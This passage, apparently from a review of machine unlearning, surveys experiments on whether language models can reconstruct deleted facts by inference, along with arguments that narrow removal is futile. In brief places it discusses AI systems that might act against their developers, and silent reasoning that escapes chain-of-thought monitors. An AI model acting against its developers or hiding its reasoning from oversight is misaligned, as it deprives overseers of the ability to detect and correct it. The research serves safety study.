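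For each model, Wang and colleagues targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting paths. They compared deleting the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact the program had found, and the targets plus the minimum cut. The table gives their results for a version of negative preference optimization that also trains the model on facts it should keep. "Nearby facts unchanged" is the share of questions about neighbouring but unrelated facts that the model answered the same way as before the deletion.

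| Model | Facts to delete | Effectiveness | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100 targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts (639) | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest cut (232) | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts (616) | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
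| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest cut (236) | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

On Gemma, deleting all the supporting facts broke nearly every path to the deleted fact but changed the model's answers to about four-fifths of the nearby questions. The minimum cut avoided most of those changes but left many paths in place. On Qwen, the minimum cut came much closer to breaking every path while leaving nearby answers unchanged.

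A developer who tested only general knowledge could have missed the damage. In the Gemma run that changed four-fifths of the nearby answers, the model's score on a broad academic test fell only from 0.760 to 0.748.

On Qwen, the minimum cut also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Its average effectiveness across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. With one method, it fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that their program may have missed more of the paths leading to the additional targets. The decline is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove a field of expertise, which contains far more than 200 facts.

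### What the effectiveness score measures

Wang and colleagues calculate effectiveness from the supporting facts, which they test with multiple-choice questions. A path scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, the path's confidence *C* is the model's confidence in the weakest fact on it, and the score is the proportion by which this has fallen:

$$s(P)=1-\frac{C_{\text{after}}(P)}{C_{\text{before}}(P)}$$

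They average the scores of each target's paths, then average over all the targets.

The score therefore measures whether the premises survive, not whether the model can still state the target or would infer it from the premises if asked. A model might know who Ron's and Ginny's fathers are without connecting the two facts, in which case a low score would exaggerate the danger. A high score can also mislead, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may only mean that the unlearning has suppressed the fact. Deeb and Roger's recovery experiments give good reason to suspect this.

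Dahal and colleagues tested the unlearned models themselves, using questions that require combining several facts. Higher scores mean worse answers. After unlearning with negative preference optimization, Llama 3's score on these questions rose from 0.112 to 0.406, which suggests that it could still answer many of them. Mistral's score rose to 0.998, but it was already 0.582 before unlearning. Mistral had answered many of the questions poorly while it still had all the facts, so its later failures are weak evidence that unlearning stopped it from combining them.

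Wang and colleagues' score is an average over paths, so a target can also score high while one path to it remains. Their program found about 20 accepted paths per target on Qwen. If unlearning broke 19 of them and left one untouched, the target would score 0.95, although one path is enough to infer it. Their formal definition of deep unlearning is stricter, requiring the model's confidence to fall below a threshold on every path.

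A broken model can also get a perfect score. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to delete all of Gemma's supporting facts, effectiveness reached 1.000, but the model changed its answer to every nearby question and scored zero on the reasoning test. It had lost the premises and nearly everything else the researchers measured, except general knowledge.

Deleting only the targets produced surprisingly high scores, between 0.79 and 0.84 for four of the five methods on Qwen. The supporting paths exclude the target, so these scores reflect damage to facts the method was not asked to delete for that target. The methods did much less damage to unrelated nearby facts, leaving more than 85% of the answers unchanged.

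Part of the explanation is that a path breaks if any one of its facts is damaged. If unlearning damaged 40% of the supporting facts at random, it would break 64% of the two-fact paths and 78% of the three-fact ones. The targets may also support one another, since a target in one case can be a premise in another.

Connected facts may also be more vulnerable to unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) compared how well models answered questions with how closely the people and things named in them were connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, models did better on questions about well-connected people and things. After a form of gradient ascent, they did slightly worse on these than on the less connected ones. The correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.25, but negative for all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues think that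 connected facts share weights, so deleting one damages the others. With Who's Harry Potter, another unlearning method, the correlation remained positive, so the effect depends on the method.

The accidental damage to supporting facts also depends on how much of the model the developer retrains. When Wang and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen instead of changing all its weights, deleting the targets alone gave scores between −0.64 and 0.11. A negative score means that, on balance, the model became more confident about the supporting facts. Developers therefore can't rely on accidental damage to remove those facts.

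The minimum cut gave the method 236 training examples, while the target-only set gave it 100, and that difference alone could explain the cut's higher score. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen by enlarging the target-only set to 236 examples. The cut still scored higher with all five methods, by 0.03 to 0.17, but it also changed more of the nearby answers with each. For the method in the table, the original target-only set scored 0.555, the larger one 0.716, and the cut 0.883. With that method, about half of the gain that seemed to come from choosing the right facts therefore came from the extra training.

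### Families and scientific fields

Wu and colleagues could write down every rule their definition needed, but even family rules are easy to get wrong. The rule about husbands and fathers fails if Camila is Wyatt's stepmother. Two of the ten rules they print for deriving "child" would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, and the list omits the rule from their main example.

Nobody has a comparable list for chemistry or biology, where many inferences do not fit into triples. Dahal and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with everyday knowledge, such as what an object is for. They did not use such questions to test chains of reasoning, because the questions often have several good answers. They also found these everyday associations harder to delete than facts from Wikidata.

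With a judge model, nobody has to write the rules in advance, but the judge can only recognise inferences it can follow, among facts that somebody has already collected. For a hazardous field, it would need to understand the target knowledge very well. The search would also produce a list of ways to infer that knowledge, which the developer would have to keep secret.

Whether a fact has been deeply unlearned depends on the rules used for deduction, and adding a rule can only enlarge the deductive closure. A developer might delete enough to stop one model from deriving the target, but a better reasoner might still derive it from the same remaining facts. Some knowledge, such as the reactor measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940, does not follow from the rest of a field under any rules. The minimal set to delete then contains only the fact itself and any other statements that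 reveal it.

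## The argument that narrow removal is futile

In *UnUnlearning*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue that a model can still behave as if it has a piece of knowledge after a developer has removed that knowledge perfectly. They explain this with a toy theory of animals.

### Tigers, cats and zebras

Shumailov and colleagues divide what a model knows into axioms, the smallest units of knowledge, and theorems, which follow from them. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

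Suppose a developer does not want the model to reason about tigers and removes that concept completely. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. Removing "striped" as well would make it worse at zebras. A user can therefore write in the prompt that a certain animal is a big, striped cat, and then ask about that animal. If *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the unlearned one and *X̂* stands for questions about tigers, the claim is that

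$$\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X)\;\approx\;M(\hat X)$$

In words, the unlearned model with a definition in its prompt gives about the same answers as the original model gave without one.

A better unlearning method would not prevent this. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw any text about tigers, and that model would still have learned about cats, size and stripes.

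Defining the task more strictly does not help either. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the effect of particular examples ("untraining") from removing the whole concept they illustrate ("unlearning"). For example, a developer deletes two circles and a star from a collection of shapes and retrains the model. The retrained model still recognises the deleted circles, because the collection contains many others, but it no longer recognises the star. To unlearn circles, the developer would have to remove the influence of every circle. In the tiger example, the developer has done the equivalent by removing the whole concept of a tiger, but the user's definition still restores it.

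Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which means continually screening prompts and answers for attempts to reintroduce the removed knowledge. They acknowledge that filtering has limits too, partly because the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. They also consider training the model to treat certain topics as forbidden. But the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user might learn from each refusal which answers are worth pursuing.

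The argument rests on examples rather than experiments. The tiger example is also partly a case of resupply, because the user already knows what a tiger is and gives the model the definition. The model can infer from that definition that a tiger has a tail, but not how long a tigress is pregnant.

### Four premises

Shumailov and colleagues claim only that unlearning is not enough. A stronger argument concludes that removing a narrow piece of knowledge is futile. It has four premises:

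1. The target knowledge follows from the retained knowledge.
2. An available reasoner, whether a person or a model, can find the derivation.
3. Finding it costs less than obtaining the knowledge elsewhere.
4. The result is reliable enough to act on.

If all four are true, the argument goes, removal makes no practical difference.

*Critique of machine unlearning*, a post on LessWrong, comes close to the first two premises. Its example is a model that can infer that zebras are animals because it knows that zebras are mammals and that mammals are animals. A developer who wants to remove that conclusion has three options. Deleting one of the supporting facts removes something the developer wanted to keep. Disabling the model's ability to draw inferences would make it practically useless. The developer could also train the model to reason normally except in this one case, but neural networks tend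 to learn simple rules, and a rule with an arbitrary exception is not simple. The post predicts that such an exception would either be easy to get around or damage the model's reasoning more widely.

That is a good reason to expect difficulty, but deleting supporting facts does not always do much damage, as Wang and colleagues' minimum cut on Qwen showed.

### Facts that theory does not supply

Much practical knowledge does not follow from general knowledge, because somebody had to measure it or find it by trial and error. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but had no realistic chance of discovering relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, detailed records of the planets' movements and the experimental results that prompted the theory. Luuk thinks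 a superintelligent AI would be equally unable to make such discoveries without the necessary evidence.

However, Archimedes is a poor comparison for narrow removal. Luuk imagines the path to relativity as 1,000 steps, with Archimedes at about step 150 and Einstein at about step 950. Removing one narrow topic and keeping the rest of modern science leaves a model much closer to Einstein's position. The model may also be able to make a good estimate of a missing fact from related facts it retains, such as the length of a tiger's pregnancy from those of lions and leopards.

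Luuk also responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a superintelligence might infer so much from scant evidence that withholding information would not reliably limit its power. Luuk answers that discoveries made by reasoning became knowledge only after experiments confirmed them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. This example supports both sides. Someone willing to act on the unconfirmed theory would have been right, but the theory did not specify the particle's mass, which physicists had to measure.

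Researchers can partly test whether a model could do without a particular piece of training data. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a memorization score that Feldman proposed in 2020. For a training example with input *x* and correct answer *y*, it is

$$\text{mem}(x)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x\})}[f(x)=y]$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on all the data *D* gives an example's label. The second is the same probability for a model trained without that example. If someone has mislabelled a photograph of a cat as a chair, a model will give that label only if it saw the photograph in training, so the score is close to 1. A correctly labelled cat scores close to 0, because the model can learn to recognise it from other photographs of cats.

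A developer could make the same comparison for a fact by leaving out every document that states it. A high score would mean that this model could not work the fact out from the rest of its training data, though a better reasoner still might.

Facts with few connections to other facts are the easiest to remove permanently. *Critique of machine unlearning* accepts that unlearning may work for private data and other rare facts. Roger (2024) provides some experimental support for this in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about a study by Deeb and Roger. One of their four datasets paired invented names with random birthdays. After correcting an error in that dataset, they could no longer recover the unlearned birthdays, although they could still recover the unlearned facts in the other three datasets.

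A random birthday cannot be inferred from anything, which might explain the result. Roger finds this plausible but points out that the exact years of historical events, which were recovered, also seem largely unconnected. He suspects the result arose partly because the model learned the birthdays in brief extra training, which is easier to undo than its original training.

### Conclusions that nobody draws

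A person can know everything needed for a conclusion and never reach it. But in the standard systems of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, anyone who knows a set of statements also knows everything that follows from them. Someone who had just learned the rules of chess would therefore know the best move in every position. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*, 2019).

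Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book laid the foundations of the field, recognised that someone who knows one statement may fail to see that it entails another, particularly if both are complicated. One later solution to this problem distinguishes implicit from explicit knowledge. A person implicitly knows everything that follows from what they know, but explicitly knows only the part they are aware of.

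The deductive closure that Wu and colleagues used to define deep unlearning corresponds to implicit knowledge. If the target is in a model's closure, a perfect reasoner could derive it, but an actual model might never do so. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. Even if a derivation needs only two facts, a model with a million facts would have about 500 billion pairs to search.

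But the futility argument only requires a reasoner to find one derivation of the target, not to know every consequence. Someone who asks how Ruth is related to Daniel has already ruled out nearly all of those pairs, because only facts about their families matter. A user with some expertise can also suggest the intermediate steps. *Critique of machine unlearning* notes that models can already combine separately learned facts in this way, though not with perfect accuracy, and this ability seems to improve every year.

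A developer therefore can't rely for long on the limits of current models' reasoning. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't remove more facts from their copies, and those users can question the model with help from any better one that appears later.

### What removal costs the user

Removal may slow a user down even if they can derive the target more easily than they can find it elsewhere. Suppose they could get the answer from an unfiltered model in a minute, derive it with a filtered model in a month, or find it in libraries in six months. The third premise is true here, because deriving the answer is faster than searching libraries, but removal has still delayed the user by almost a month.

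More generally, let *a* be the cost of asking a model that still has the knowledge, *d* the cost of deriving it, and *e* the cost of finding it elsewhere. A user who takes the cheapest remaining route pays an extra

$$\min(d,e)-a$$

Removal makes no difference only if the user has an alternative that takes almost as little effort as asking an unfiltered model. This is a stronger premise than the one the argument states. The alternative could be deriving the removed knowledge from what the model still knows. It could also be a search engine, in which case removal achieves little even if nobody can reconstruct anything.

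Secrecy, too, usually protects knowledge by making it harder to work out. It delayed the Livermore physicists but did not stop them. However, a model may be able to do in an afternoon the reading and calculation that took the physicists months. The difficulty of a derivation also protects the knowledge only until someone publishes the result, because after that everyone else can look it up.

Faster reasoning helps less if the user has to run experiments. Luuk simulated agents that choose which hypotheses to test. An agent's intelligence did not affect how long each test took. When each test took 100 units of time, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units to finish. When each test took one unit, as it might in a purely digital field, a similar agent needed 9.4 units. The scenarios differed in other respects, but test length accounted for most of the gap.

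Luuk concludes that developers can make restrictions on knowledge hard to get around, and that starting with less knowledge slows even a superintelligent agent. The simulation gives this only limited support. The slow agents that started with 10% of the relevant knowledge also had slow tests. With fast tests and no approval delays, the best agent starting from 10% finished in 9.4 units, while a nearly perfect one starting from 70% in a different scenario took about 13. Luuk also acknowledges that the simulation leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. It therefore cannot show how much effort a derivation would take someone who needs no experiments.

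### Errors in a long derivation

A derivation with many steps can fail even if each step is quite reliable. Suppose a genealogist asks a model to trace one line of Daniel's family back ten generations, and the model has a 95% chance of identifying each parent correctly. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance that the whole line is right is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

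At 99% reliability per step, the chance of a correct result rises to about 90%. But over fifty steps, the same reliability gives only about a 60% chance. The genealogist also cannot tell a correct line from an incorrect one by looking at it.

Real errors are often not independent. A model that misreads a certain style of handwriting may misread it in several generations. For the same average accuracy, errors that cluster like this make a completely correct line more likely than the formula suggests. They also make retrying less useful, because the model is likely to repeat its mistake.

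Checking can make a long derivation much more reliable. If an old register lets the genealogist confirm the final name, she can reject wrong answers and ask again. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being correct, at least one of five will be correct about 99% of the time.

She could also check each generation as she goes. Suppose she catches nine out of ten errors, never rejects a correct name, and repeats any step that fails the check. Each step is then about 99.5% reliable, and the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to about 95%.

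Errors therefore provide less protection when answers are easier to check. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works. Luuk treats mathematics and purely digital fields as exceptions to the claim that testing slows discovery. In biology or chemistry, checking an answer may require a laboratory, weeks of work and the tacit skill to tell whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was badly done.

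### No guarantee does not mean no effect

A single case in which someone reconstructs the removed knowledge is enough to show that removal guarantees nothing, and the tiger example supports that claim. The example falls far short of showing that removal achieves nothing, because for that a critic has to show that reconstruction is easy and reliable for nearly all the knowledge and users the developer is worried about.

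Most published criticism makes only the first claim. Shumailov and colleagues call unlearning an incomplete solution. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may rebuild a capability by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept. The paper calls for tests of this, because a model that cannot reproduce the deleted text may still have the capability. But it also says unlearning shows "undeniable promise" for reducing risks and is most workable for removing specific personal data.

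A safeguard can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by a researcher who worked on unlearning, describes safety as coming from several layers of defence that together bring average risk close to zero. On this view, a developer should ask how much protection removal adds beyond the other layers.

Roger describes one way narrow removal could help. He is concerned with AI systems that might act against their developers as well as with people who misuse them. He thinks some information is so hard to rediscover that removing it would help even against a model that reasons well without writing out its reasoning. A model could probably work out other information if it had enough time to think, but removing that information can still help if the developer monitors the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before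 answering. A model that remembers a fact can state it immediately, but one that has to derive it may write down the steps, where a monitor can see them.

In the payroll example, a log that included the model's reasoning might show the subtraction. But a model may do a short derivation without writing it out, and developers can't monitor downloaded models.

Roger also expects that as AI systems become more powerful, there will be more abilities that developers cannot usefully remove, and doubts that removal would contain a radically superintelligent system. A developer who finds that today's models cannot reconstruct the target knowledge would therefore need to repeat the test whenever a model that reasons substantially better appears.

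## Who draws the inference, the model or the user

If a language model learns both totals from the payroll example, the model or the user still has to subtract one from the other to get the woman's salary. The model could do this during training and store the salary as if it had read it somewhere. It could also do the subtraction while answering a question, or a user could ask for each total separately and do the subtraction themselves.

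The developer needs a different test in each case. A direct question should reveal a salary that the model inferred during training, and the developer can try to make the model unlearn it like any other fact. If the model makes the inference while answering, it may need time to reason, so a test that allows only an immediate answer can miss it. If the user does the subtraction, the model doesn't have to reason.

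### Inference during training

Researchers use the term out-of-context reasoning for when a model draws a conclusion from information it learned in training that is not in its prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment with a fictional chatbot called Pangolin. Researchers trained a model on text describing Pangolin's behavior, including that it speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German.

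Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, further training on 25,225 statements split equally among Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with each city's name replaced by a code such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between one of these hidden cities and a known city, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

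They then asked the model what City 50337 was. The prompt contained none of the statements, and the model had to answer without writing its reasoning. It named the correct city 56% of the time on average. A question about the local food required a further step, from the city to its country. The model gave the correct food a 57% probability when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

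The other four tasks used simple mathematics. In one, the model was trained on single flips of biased coins and had to report the bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine many examples. Its answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave 80% a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin.

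In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could write out the rule for most of the simple ones, such as "add 14", but had trouble with more complicated ones. A harder version mixed two unnamed functions, and the model identified the pair only slightly better than a baseline. In the last task, the model learned whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even, and had to work out the hidden values. It gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

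GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. They left out the 19 functions because training GPT-4 on them would have cost too much. They also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, again without written reasoning, and the model did worse on every task than it had after training. They concluded that the model had probably made the inference during training and stored the result.

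Treutlein and colleagues stress that this ability was unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because that would require much more complex inferences. The hidden-city data also contained only clues, whereas clues in real training data are scattered among a vast amount of irrelevant text.

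*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a second study from the same year, found almost no such ability. The researchers worked mainly with the 13-billion-weight model LLaMA2-13B. They taught it facts about the birth years of invented people until it could recall more than 90% of them, then asked questions that required combining two facts. When asked whether two people were born in the same year, it was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to infer someone's birth year from that of a person born in the same year, it scored 5%, the same as guessing among 20 years. Putting the two facts side by side in the training text hardly helped. With the same facts in the prompt, the model scored between 85% and 100%.

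The difference probably comes from what the training rewarded. Treating City 50337 as Paris, which the model already knew well, made each of the thousands of statements about the city easier to predict. Connecting two invented people's birth years did not help Hu and colleagues' model predict anything in its training text. If this explanation is right, a removed fact is more likely to return during training when it helps predict a large amount of retained text than when it only follows from two isolated statements.

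Models can also draw false inferences during training. In experiments on five models, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that correct inferences and hallucinations come from the same process, in which the model links concepts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. For example, a model might be trained on text about several people from one village who all speak Welsh and happen to keep bees. If it is then trained on text about another person from the village, it may reasonably infer that she speaks Welsh, but also infer without good reason that she keeps bees. A user who gets both answers cannot tell which one to trust.

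### Combining two facts in an answer

A model that has not stored a conclusion may still infer it when someone asks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the names and descriptions of invented chatbots, but not on any conversations with them. After seeing some typical replies in its prompt, the model could correctly name at least one of the chatbots by combining those replies with a description it had learned in training.

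For reconstruction, both facts usually have to come from the model's memory. Researchers study this with two-hop questions, such as "Who is the mother of Daniel's mother?" The model has to recall that Daniel's mother is Miriam and that Miriam's mother is Ruth. A model can know both facts and still answer wrongly, a problem known as the compositionality gap. According to research that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews, a model often identifies the linking person in its earlier layers, but its later layers do not use that information.

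Written reasoning makes this easier. Once the model has written "Daniel's mother is Miriam", the name is part of the text, and the model only has to answer an ordinary question about Miriam's mother. But it still has to recall each fact. Hu and colleagues trained their model to write out the relevant facts before answering. This helped when the model had to recall two people's birth years, but it did no better than guessing when it had to recall which people shared a birth year.

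How well models do this silently depends heavily on their training and the prompt. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, could solve two-hop puzzles without being told the linking concept, but needed about 20 solved examples in the prompt to do so with high accuracy. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) set a harder test with invented facts, using linking names that had never appeared in a two-hop question during training. A standard model answered almost none of these questions.

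Zhang and Chen then built models that run through their layers twice and pass the linking name from the first run to the second, much as if the model had written it down. Two of the three versions answered nearly every question when the training covered only the final answers. But developers train language models to predict every word, and when these models were trained that way, their accuracy rose and then fell. The models could still recall both facts after they had lost the ability to combine them.

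Other designs may make silent reasoning more dependable. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that, in tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-hop questions and clearly beat the other silent methods. If larger models were built with a similar method, a developer who monitors written reasoning for signs of reconstruction would see fewer of those signs.

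For now, these results suggest that developers should let a model reason in writing when they test whether it can reconstruct removed knowledge. A model that fails to combine two facts instantly may combine them after writing a few lines of reasoning, and users can normally let it do so.

### Making a model forget a result and asking for it back

Two-hop questions test only short inferences. To test whether a model can reconstruct something more substantial, researchers can remove a known result and ask the model to derive it again. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed this as a test of whether AI can make discoveries. The developer would remove a theorem, its paraphrases and every intermediate result that leads to it, then give the model only basic axioms and tools. Yang did not run the experiment. The test would remove more than is necessary for studying narrow removal, in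 which the developer deliberately keeps much of the supporting knowledge.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a version closer to narrow removal. They used three open models with four to twelve billion weights and 20 classic algorithms, step-by-step methods for solving computing problems such as finding the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they trained a model to give readable answers that revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, 90% to 96% of answers to test questions revealed nothing about the algorithm, depending on the model.

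The researchers then set programming problems that needed the missing algorithm, with a time limit that slower methods would exceed. The model could run its code, and a second copy of the model commented on failed attempts. Each model got 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words. The table shows the average share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of algorithms the model recovered at least once.

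| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10 of 20) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and these tended to rest on a simple idea. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 96% of its attempts at Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest total. No model found Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers, which depends on a non-obvious way to save one multiplication.

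Comments on failed attempts helped the models succeed more often but did not help them recover additional algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered ten algorithms whether it received no comments, comments from a copy of itself or comments from a stronger model. A general hint added three more. The model seems to have lacked the right idea for those three, and a user who knew a little about the subject could have supplied it.

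Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could reinvent, because unlearning may have left traces of the algorithms behind. Their results for Dijkstra's shortest-route algorithm support this concern, since it was the least thoroughly forgotten algorithm in all three models and two of them recovered it in more than half of their attempts.

But unlearning can also damage a model's reasoning, which would make the success rates too low. When the researchers removed one text-processing algorithm from Gemma, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46%. It then failed every attempt to reinvent the algorithm without a step-by-step explanation, and some of those failures may have been caused by this damage.

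The researchers also tested how much unmodified models depend on memory by preventing four of them from writing the algorithms' names. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. Two of these models had 27 and 31 billion weights, but the researchers did not run the full unlearning experiment on any model above 12 billion. Their results therefore do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could reinvent.

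### Models that have read only old text

Another way to study rediscovery is to train a model from scratch on text written before the discovery. If the texts are dated correctly, the model has no remnants of unlearned knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting a modern model to write as if it were 1914 did not produce convincing results. According to the paper, only training on period text is certain to avoid later knowledge. Its example is GPT-1914, which was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. But GPT-1914 is about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it is unclear whether such models can ever reason as well as modern ones.

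A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They have not reported any such rediscovery.

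They tested whether these models could learn to program in Python, a modern language, from a few examples in the prompt. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

It is also hard to keep later text out of a collection of old text. An earlier version of talkie contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-weight version contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues attribute this to later text that their filter missed. A developer who filters out hazardous material faces the same problem and has to identify text by its subject, which is harder to recognise than its date.

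A few documents missed during removal could substantially help a model reconstruct the knowledge. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether models the size of GPT-2 could discover the number zero from arithmetic that never used it. The models could not do so unaided, but improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples. Models that had already learned ordinary language needed about half as many examples.

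In tests based on the history of science, a model can also appear to reason when it is only recognising the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation of existing ideas. It was right in 87% of trials when the researchers used the original names, but only 48% when they replaced them, about the same as guessing. It still got Einstein's relativity right every time, because the formula was recognisable even with different symbols. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn famous discoveries into puzzles without technical terms to prevent recall, but the relativity result suggests this may not always work.

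Even a perfectly clean historical model would be a poor substitute for a filtered modern one because, like Archimedes, it lacks most of the surrounding knowledge. If talkie fails to invent the helicopter, a developer can infer very little about whether a modern model could reconstruct one missing topic.

### Results that a model can calculate or prove

New research problems with unpublished answers are a better test for the strongest models, because the answers should be missing from the training data while the theory and earlier papers around them are still there. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems, collected from experts in theoretical physics. A leading specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

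One problem resembles a published calculation about black holes, but in four dimensions instead of five. Solving it requires knowing the earlier work, adapting its equations and writing a program to solve them, because they have no exact solution. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day.

With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for an average of less than $3 per problem. Without web search, it got 46, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, solved 25 and 26 problems without web search.

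Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. These models can therefore derive many unpublished results, as long as they retain the related work. Removing only the final answer to such a calculation would do almost nothing to stop them from deriving it.

The test has some limitations. Each model attempted the full set only once, so small differences in the scores may be due to chance. Some experts had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so answers may have leaked. Solving the problems also requires applying known techniques to new cases, not developing a new theory.

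Models can do more in mathematics than routine calculation. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, recounts that AI solved hundreds of very difficult problems within a few weeks that autumn, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As further evidence of this progress, Humphries cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in November. A computer can check every step of it, but human experts do not yet understand it. Chandra and colleagues note that some people who got AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical training.

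These results make it much harder to argue that models can only repeat what they have read. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts that AI is rapidly mastering deduction but argues that it lacks a way to form new explanations, such as the idea behind general relativity. This limitation might protect some knowledge that requires a new theory. But a person trying to reconstruct a known hazard rarely needs a new theory, because the relevant one is usually in textbooks.

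In the physics problems, the experts had already turned a broad scientific question into a precise calculation and supplied every quantity the model needed. Laboratory facts are different because they often do not follow from theory. A model cannot calculate the conditions under which a delicate experiment works if they depend on properties that nobody has measured or that appear only in the removed documents. It also cannot test a guess about a laboratory procedure from inside a chat, whereas an agent solving a physics problem can run a program, see that the result makes no sense and try again.

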